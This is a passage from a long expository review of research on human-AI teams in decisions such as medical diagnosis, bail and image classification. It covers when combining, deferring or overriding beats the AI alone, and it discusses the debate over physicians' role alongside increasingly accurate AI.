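The two examples have the same averages for the doctors and the algorithm, and the same weights. In each, the doctors rely more on the algorithm where it is better. The team beats the algorithm only in the second example, where the partners' strengths differ more. In the first, the doctors' advantage on type 2 is too small to make up for the 25% weight they give their own much worse judgments of type 1.

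Combining judgments can help even when both partners do worse on the same type of case. In another of the paper's examples, both do worse on type 1, but the doctors are almost perfect on type 2, and the team's average loss is again 0.45.

Under the same assumptions, complementarity always leaves at least one type of patient worse off than with the doctors alone. In the second example, the loss for type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type 2 patients mostly belong to one ethnic group, a hospital might reject the system despite its lower average loss.

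### Adding weaker people to language models

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced Steyvers and colleagues' model with a simpler method, logistic regression. For a question with two options, each member's judgment becomes a number. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign is positive for option A and negative for option B. The regression learns a weight for each member from past cases and adds up the weighted numbers:

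evidence for A = constant + human weight × human's signed confidence + AI weight × AI's signed confidence

Suppose the constant is zero, the human's weight is 1 and the AI's is 2. If the human chooses A with confidence 0.9 and the AI chooses B with confidence 0.3, the evidence is 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the team answers A. If the AI's confidence is 0.6 instead, the evidence is 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.3, and the team answers B. If confidence is ignored, every judgment has size 1, so the evidence in any such disagreement is 1 − 2 = −1 and the team always gives the AI's answer.

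Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience results. Each question shows two versions of a published abstract, one with altered findings, and the participant must pick the original. The human answers came from 171 neuroscience experts, who judged three questions each. The AI answers came from three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. Each model chose the version it rated more probable, and the difference between its two ratings served as its confidence.

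All three models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with another model, because the same questions tended to be difficult for all the models. When the researchers removed confidence from the regression, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams of models alone. The bare-answers result predicts this failure for a pair.

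Confidence mattered less on Steyvers and colleagues' distorted pictures. With heavy distortion, most of the classifiers were better than people. Adding a person still improved teams of classifiers, but removing confidence made no detectable difference to the mixed teams. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' probabilities, which were nearly always high and so carried little information.

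The BrainBench result comes from favorable conditions. Because a vastly superior AI might leave people nothing to add, Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best-performing models. For the same reason, they used questions written by GPT-4 instead of by experts, since the models' lead over people was smaller on GPT-4's questions. Their experiment shows that people who are somewhat less accurate than the models can help, but not how much less accurate they can be before they stop helping.

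### Diagnoses from physicians and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses on a much larger scale. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practice on cases with known solutions. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

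People and models describe the same disease in different words, so Zöller and colleagues matched every diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave a first-place diagnosis 1 point, a second-place one 1/2, a third-place one 1/3 and so on, and multiplied each score by a weight for the physicians or for the particular model. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

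For example, suppose a model with weight 1.5 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points and the clot gets 0.75. A physician with weight 1 names only the clot, raising its total to 1.75. The clot now ranks first because the model also listed it. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that the gains hold particularly for open-ended questions, possibly because yes-or-no questions leave no room for a second choice.

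Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved all five. The most accurate model gained the least. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. That works out to about 10% of all cases for the model with the fewest misses. When a model and a physician were both wrong, they rarely put the same wrong diagnosis first, so combining their answers spread the errors across many diseases and let the correct answers add up.

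This was a simulation using recorded answers, and no physician saw the combined list or treated a patient. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, because the platform's editors may favor instructive cases over routine ones. The models are also several generations old.

Consulting a physician on every case would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another expert only when the first physician and the AI disagree, or when the physician is unsure. In the earlier yes-or-no example with an AI and two people, the second person's vote can change the result only when the first person and the AI disagree. That happens in 26% of cases, so the team could reach the same 92.8% accuracy with an average of 1.26 human judgments per case instead of 2.

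### Letting the AI shorten the list

The AI can also rule out some options and leave a person to choose from the rest, as in the systems De Toni and colleagues studied. A common way to build this shorter list is *conformal prediction*, explained in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025). Developers take past cases with known answers and check what probability the AI gave the right answer in each. They then choose a cutoff low enough to include, say, 90% of those right answers. If the cutoff is 15%, the list for a new case contains every answer the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

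If the new cases resemble the old ones, the right answer will be on the list at least 90% of the time on average. When it isn't, the person can't get the case right. A lower cutoff reduces that risk but leaves more wrong answers to choose from.

Paat and Shen extend the method to groups of people. Their procedure leaves out anyone whose first answer is not on the AI's list, and favors those whose past record suggests their answer is reliable. In simulations with recorded human answers, the procedure did better than choosing people at random. But this comparison doesn't show whether a less accurate person improves on the AI.

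Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a game where the AI alone was much better than people alone. Players tried to contain a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares by choosing one burning square to extinguish at each step. An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and players could choose only squares whose score was close enough to the best one. A single setting controlled how close the score had to be. At one extreme the AI in effect made every choice, and at the other the player could pick any burning square.

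The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games under different settings. At the best setting, which was fairly restrictive, their average result was 29.65% better than unaided players' and 2.31% better than the AI's. The AI ruled out the worst moves and players chose among moves it rated almost equally, so they didn't have to judge when to trust the AI and couldn't replace a good move with one it rated far worse.

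The improvement over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured the improvement, which tends to exaggerate its size. They also acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent real decisions. Although each choice was limited, the player still had to choose at every step, so a gain of about 2% required a person's attention throughout the game.

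## When the human sees the AI's answer and has the final say

Most decision aids set no such limit. A doctor or judge who sees the AI's answer can replace it with any other, and the main argument for giving people this power is that they notice exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone sensible would ignore its prediction.

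In a *broken-leg case*, only the person is right, because they know a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research on clinicians who could see a formula's conclusion and depart from it. It found that clinicians identified too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. A broken leg keeps almost everyone at home, but a clinician may give the same weight to a detail that barely changes the odds, such as how cheerful a patient seems.

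### Counting good and bad overrides

The condition that Campagner and colleagues proved for beating a more accurate AI comes down to comparing two counts. Suppose the person keeps every answer on which they and the AI agree. The final answers then differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it. On a yes-or-no question, one of two different answers must be right. Each override therefore either corrects an AI error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so

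team's right answers = AI's right answers + correct overrides − harmful overrides

The team beats the AI exactly when correct overrides outnumber harmful ones. If the AI is the better member, beating it also means beating the human. (With more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing.)

The larger the AI advantage, the harder this is. Take the 1,000 cases where the AI gets 900 right and the human 800. They disagree on 200, of which the AI gets 150 right and the human 50. A person who overrides the AI in a random selection of these disagreements does three times as much harm as good. To come out ahead, they must be more than three times as likely to override the AI when they are right as when they are wrong. In general, the ratio they have to exceed is

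cases only the AI gets right / cases only the human gets right

Someone who overrides the AI in 40 of the 50 cases where they are right, and in 30 of the 150 where they are wrong, raises the total to 910. If they override it in 60 of the 150 instead, the total falls to 880. They are still twice as likely to override when they are right (80% against 40%), but this AI is right in three times as many of these cases as they are, so they lose more correct answers than they gain.

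### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In one of them, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans:

| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 947 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 202 | 21 |
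| Wrong | Right | 46 | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 82 |

(These counts add up to 1,548, although 12 radiologists and the reported 120 lesions would give 1,440.)

The AI was right 1,242 times (80%) and the final answers were right 1,196 times (77%). The radiologists made 202 correct overrides and 238 harmful ones, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they had agreed with the AI. Eleven of those changes were for the worse and one was for the better.

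The radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI. To beat the AI, they needed to be more than 1.27 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. They kept 91% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.08.

The results of all seven studies were:

| Task | Clinicians' first answers | AI alone | Final answers | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides |
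|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 | 345 |
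| Lesions in the large bowel | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 | 251 |

AI advice produced augmentation in every study. Complementarity occurred in the three studies where the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI, but not in the four where the AI alone was more accurate. This pattern matches the split by relative accuracy in the meta-analyses.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that the clinicians too rarely accepted the AI's corrections. When only the AI was right, clinicians in the four failed studies kept their own wrong answers 59% to 84% of the time. They corrected the AI readily enough. When only the clinicians were right, they kept their answers 85% to 91% of the time, more often than in two of the successful studies (78% for colitis and 64% for the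 large bowel).

In the cases where the team failed to beat the AI, clinicians also needed to meet a higher threshold. On the heart tracings, they were 1.45 times as likely to keep the AI's answer when it was right as when it was wrong, but they needed a ratio above 2.08 to beat the AI. On colitis, the ratio was only 1.17, but the clinicians were more accurate than the AI and so needed only 0.82. Although they were worse at choosing when to override than the clinicians who read the heart tracings, their final answers easily beat the AI and were also more accurate than the clinicians alone.

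Seven studies can't establish this pattern firmly. Five of them, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, and a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice. Three drew on the same pool of 274 medical professionals. The studies also cast doubt on the paper's recommendation to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The clinicians did this in all seven studies, but it was not enough in four.

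### Why people override badly

A person with the final say can make two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and *under-reliance* means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only under-reliance can make the team less accurate than the AI. Someone who copies all of the AI's answers is as over-reliant as possible but exactly as accurate as the AI. In the knee study, over-reliance accounted for 21 wrong answers and under-reliance for 238.

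Over-reliance matters most when the AI is worse than its users expect. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's advice. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

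All 44 physicians completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to judge an AI's advice, and then each worked through six written cases. Those who received flawed advice in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received only accurate advice scored 84.9%. Because every physician was trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped. Bihorac also describes a larger 2023 experiment, in which Jabbour and colleagues showed systematically biased AI predictions to 457 American clinicians. The clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with these predictions than without AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to prevent this.

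People often rely too little on an AI because they misjudge their own accuracy, which also led people to delegate the wrong images in Fügener and colleagues' experiments. But even people who know their own accuracy can rely too little on the AI. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that they get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right. By the calculation in the previous section, they have only a 31% chance of being right when an AI that is 90% sure disagrees, so they should usually accept its answer.

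Incentives also affect whether people override an AI. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues that doctors take a legal risk when they follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care. If the patient is harmed, the doctor has by definition violated the standard, and if the patient does well, there are no legal consequences (reported in Littrell (2026), *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). A doctor might therefore reject advice that is probably right, and knowing their own accuracy better wouldn't change that.

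Incentives can also push people toward the AI's answer. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

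### Bail judges

Overrides in real courtrooms are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in their study of 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law required these judges to base their decisions on the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

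An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information the algorithm didn't use, including details of the charges and sometimes signs of mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 12 would have done so. Both release the same number of people, so the difference comes not from leniency but from the judge releasing some riskier defendants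 in place of safer ones.

The 12 in this example has to be an estimate, because some of the algorithm's 80 would be people the judge had jailed. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so other judges had released similar people. The researchers used those cases to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm, which shows that some people with the final say can improve on a more accurate AI. This doesn't quite prove complementarity, because nobody measured how those six would have done without the algorithm's advice.

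The good judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what set the two groups apart, the researchers built a model of each that predicted its release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The good judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever it failed to capture was useful. The other judges did worse than their model, which suggests that their use of additional information mostly added noise.

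Some of that noise came from events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other defendants whose risk was low. They also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the good judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

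A court could let only the good judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. The good judges were similar to the others in experience, demographics and political affiliation, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, so a court might need years of results before it could trust a new judge's overrides.

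### Radiologists who see the AI's probabilities

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

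The AI, which used only the X-ray, had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' independent judgments reached 0.88, a modest gain that radiologists with the final say did not achieve. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not simply ignoring it. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. The advice also helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. Overall, these effects roughly cancelled out.

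Someone who used the AI's probabilities correctly could not do worse on average by seeing them. The radiologists gave them too little weight, but that mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit. The harm arose because they also treated the AI's reading and their own as separate evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each patient, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For most patients, the best choice was deferral without advice, in which either the radiologist or the AI makes the diagnosis alone. A radiologist who could see the AI's prediction was only rarely the best choice. The AI in the experiment was a 2019 image classifier that gave probabilities without reasoning, so radiologists might respond differently to a system that can explain its predictions.

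### Doctors who consult language models

Language models explain their answers, but the first well-known trial still found little benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians and let half of them consult GPT-4. Two trials from 2025 also compared doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone. In one, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. In the other, McDuff and colleagues had 20 physicians list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, with or without a Google model trained for the task.

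| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Patient management, 2025 (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lists of diagnoses, 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The first two rows give scores for reasoning, and the third gives how often the right diagnosis was on the list. The models are now several generations old.

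None of the three teams beat the AI alone, but they fell short by very different amounts. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 closed only about an eighth of the gap between the doctors and the model. In the management trial, it closed nine-tenths, so the doctors with AI did almost as well as GPT-4. Having a doctor make the final decision therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy much. We can't tell from the averages whether the doctors in the management trial mostly copied GPT-4 or made about as many correct overrides as harmful ones. To find out, researchers would have to record each doctor's answer before and after they saw the model's.

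### The dispute over doctors' involvement

In the August 2026 essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, published in the leading medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that keeping doctors involved may soon make care worse. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

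*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) claims that language models already outperform doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who tries to correct the AI's errors is likely to add more errors than they remove. It predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

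They give two reasons for the harm. The first is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. They say that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors may lose skills they no longer practice.

Much of the evidence shows only that AI can outperform people. For instance, the essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The test didn't measure what happens when a doctor reviews the model's answers.

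The second step relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, which is a weaker result than finding that they did worse. The meta-analysis did find worse performance, but it included hardly any tests of deferral, so it is weak evidence against letting a doctor decide a few selected cases.

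The American Medical Association (AMA) disputed the essay's evidence and its idea of medicine. According to Littrell, AMA chief executive John Whyte told *Wired* that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that the AMA sees potential in these tools only as part of a care plan that a physician governs. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine. The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), from the same month, makes physicians responsible for weighing risks against each patient's wishes and for stepping in when technology fails an individual patient.

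Whyte's point about simulations is fair, and the *JAMA* article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. But the AMA hasn't shown that doctors' overrides help in real clinics either. Stepping in when technology fails means overriding the AI, so the AMA's claim can be tested with the same count of correct and harmful overrides. That count should factor in severity, since a few correct overrides that prevent deaths may outweigh many harmful ones that lead only to extra scans.

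Accountability is a separate argument for giving a person the final say. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. But accountability might not require a doctor to review every answer. A hospital could hold its doctors responsible for deciding which kinds of cases the AI may handle alone and for checking its results.

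The physician and author Robert Wachter accepts much of the *JAMA* argument. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he argues that patients don't usually know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written medical summary. In a reply included in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache," which a real patient would be unlikely to do.

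Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study of 461 real patient visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's advice then saw the patient and made the final recommendations. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's, but some of the gap may come from physicians who never read its advice.

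Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes further limits. The visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and the experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI also wasn't confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. Confidence-based routing would send these cases to doctors, and the study provides no evidence that doctors did worse on them, because there were no AI recommendations to compare with theirs.

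## What changes as AI accuracy keeps rising

A team can improve on an AI only by correcting its errors, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the AI's error rate. If the AI is 90% accurate, the team can gain at most 10 percentage points. At 99% the limit is 1 point, and at 99.9% it is 0.1 points.

Whether deferral is still worth its cost depends on how many cases the AI defers. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 cases and each deferral costs a twentieth as much as a wrong answer, so 20 deferrals must prevent one error to break even. The table gives the number of errors that deferral prevents, minus its cost measured in errors:

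| AI accuracy | AI errors | 10,000 cases go to a perfect human | 10,000 cases go to a human who is 80% right | Only cases at 60% confidence go to a human who is 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | +3,500 | +1,500 | +1,500 |
| 99% | 1,000 | −100 | −2,100 | +150 |
| 99.9% | 100 | −460 | −2,460 | +15 |

The deferred cases always contain 40% of the AI's errors. When the AI is 99% accurate, deferring 10,000 cases to a human who never makes a mistake corrects 400 errors. Deferring that many cases is no longer worthwhile, because it would have to correct 500 errors to break even.

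In the last column, the number of deferred cases falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and then to 100. Each deferral helps as much as before, because the human is still 20 points more accurate than the AI on those cases, but the total benefit shrinks tenfold at each step. If training a person and keeping them available costs as much as 100 errors, deferral is worthwhile at 99% accuracy but not at 99.9%. The last column also assumes that the most accurate AI has very good discrimination, since it must pick out 100 cases in 100,000 that contain 40 of its errors.

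A small gain can still matter if a single error is very costly. The table assumes that a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a deferral, or $200 if a deferral costs $10. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20,000 instead. When the AI is 99.9% accurate, sending 10,000 cases to a perfect human would cost $100,000 and prevent 40 errors that would have cost $800,000. Sending the same cases to the human who is 80% right would still be worse than leaving them with the AI, because that person would make 2,000 errors instead of 40. Deferring to that person could help only if their errors were much less serious than the AI's.

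### Counting the same evidence twice

When people see the AI's answer and have the final say, a more accurate AI affects the team in a different way. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI advice into two parts:

improvement over the human alone = value the AI's information adds to the human's − loss from using it badly

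The value an AI adds to a person's judgment can be much larger than the AI's value on its own. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

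But if the doctor and the AI have read the same X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Overlooking this is called *correlation neglect*, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did it.

Amin and colleagues model it with a person and an AI who estimate a number, each by averaging clues from a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let h and a be the precision of the person's and the AI's information, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let p be the precision of what is known before either looks at the case, and v the overlap. The expected squared errors are:

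person alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

person who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap: 1 / T + 2va / T², where T = p + h + a

With p and h both set to 1, the best arrangement depends on the AI's precision as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
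| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At low overlap (below 50%), even a weak AI helps, because most of its information is new to the person. At medium overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse by repeating what they already know, a more accurate one produces complementarity, and an even more accurate one should work alone. At high overlap (above 75%), the two should not work together at any level of AI accuracy.

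The AI eventually does better alone because of the person's double-counting. With an overlap of 45% and an AI precision of 2, the expected squared error is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.333 for the AI alone and 0.363 for the person with the AI. Someone who combined the two estimates correctly would reach 0.331. In this model, such a person never does worse than the AI alone, but at this level of AI precision they barely improve on it.

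Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The second condition matters most because training, or an interface that separates new information from what the person already knows, could reduce double-counting and keep the person useful for longer.

The conclusion also assumes that overlap stays the same as the AI improves. This would be roughly true if the AI kept drawing clues at random from the same sources, but the overlap could change with new sensors or if people shifted their attention to things the AI can't observe. The AI's sources must also contain enough information for it to reach the point where it should work alone. At an overlap of 10%, the formula puts that point at a precision of about 5.7, so an AI whose sources limited it to a precision of 4 would never reach it.

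The model does not include deferral. Every case in it is equally hard for the AI, so there would be no basis for choosing which ones to hand to people. The result is therefore an argument against showing people a strong AI's answer on every case, but it leaves open whether people should decide a few cases alone.

### Effort and rare errors

People may also pay less attention as an AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort to find the right one. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If each of the AI's answers has a 60% chance of being right, the person checks them all and is always right. If each has a 92% chance, checking would add only 8 points, so the person accepts them all and the team is right 92% of the time.

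The better AI has made the team less accurate, but the person is better off, because the payoff is 0.92 without effort and only 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 with it. An employer who cares only about accuracy would be worse off. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, so it doesn't describe less accurate people well.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged from 44 résumés whether applicants were good enough at math to interview. The applicants' scores on an international skills test supplied the right answers. Recruiters were randomly assigned no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or one that was always right, and those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback. On the other 32, the results were:

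| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters did slightly worse with the better of the two imperfect AIs, which was 85% accurate, but the difference in their accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a score that also counted their confidence, the difference was larger and borderline significant. The evidence on effort is stronger, although it doesn't quite show recruiters becoming inattentive. Those with the better AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. The group with the weaker AI was the one that differed, spending 10 seconds longer.

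Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to about 74%. Judged by accuracy, they should have followed it more. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate. The instructions said that one AI performed "very well" and the other "well," so the wording could have influenced the recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

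As an AI's errors become rarer, a reviewer also has to override fewer of its right answers to improve on its accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who catches 80% of a 90% accurate AI's errors improves on it only if they override fewer than 8.9% of its right answers. The limit is 0.8% for an AI that is 99% accurate, and 0.08%, or about one right answer in 1,250, for one that is 99.9% accurate.

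The recruiters' experiment can't show whether people are that careful, because its imperfect AIs were wrong on about one résumé in seven or one in four. By contrast, someone who reviews 50 cases a day from a 99.9% accurate AI would see an error about once a month. Dell'Acqua gives the example of self-driving cars, citing a US investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, some of them fatal. Crashes show how serious a missed failure can be, but not how often drivers step in successfully. An employer could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the AI's answers, though planting them frequently might make reviewers more alert than usual.

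### Skills after working with AI

If people lose skill by relying on AI, they will be less useful when it defers to them. Suppose a person gets 80% of the deferred cases right and the AI would get 60%. If the person's accuracy falls to 70%, the gain from deferral halves, from 20 percentage points to 10.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

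Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% (95% CI for the difference, −10.5 to −1.6 points). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

This was a before-and-after comparison in one country, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

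A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
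| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the researchers measured those doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days. Someone who receives an AI's deferred cases is in the same situation, so the Polish result may be more relevant to deferral.

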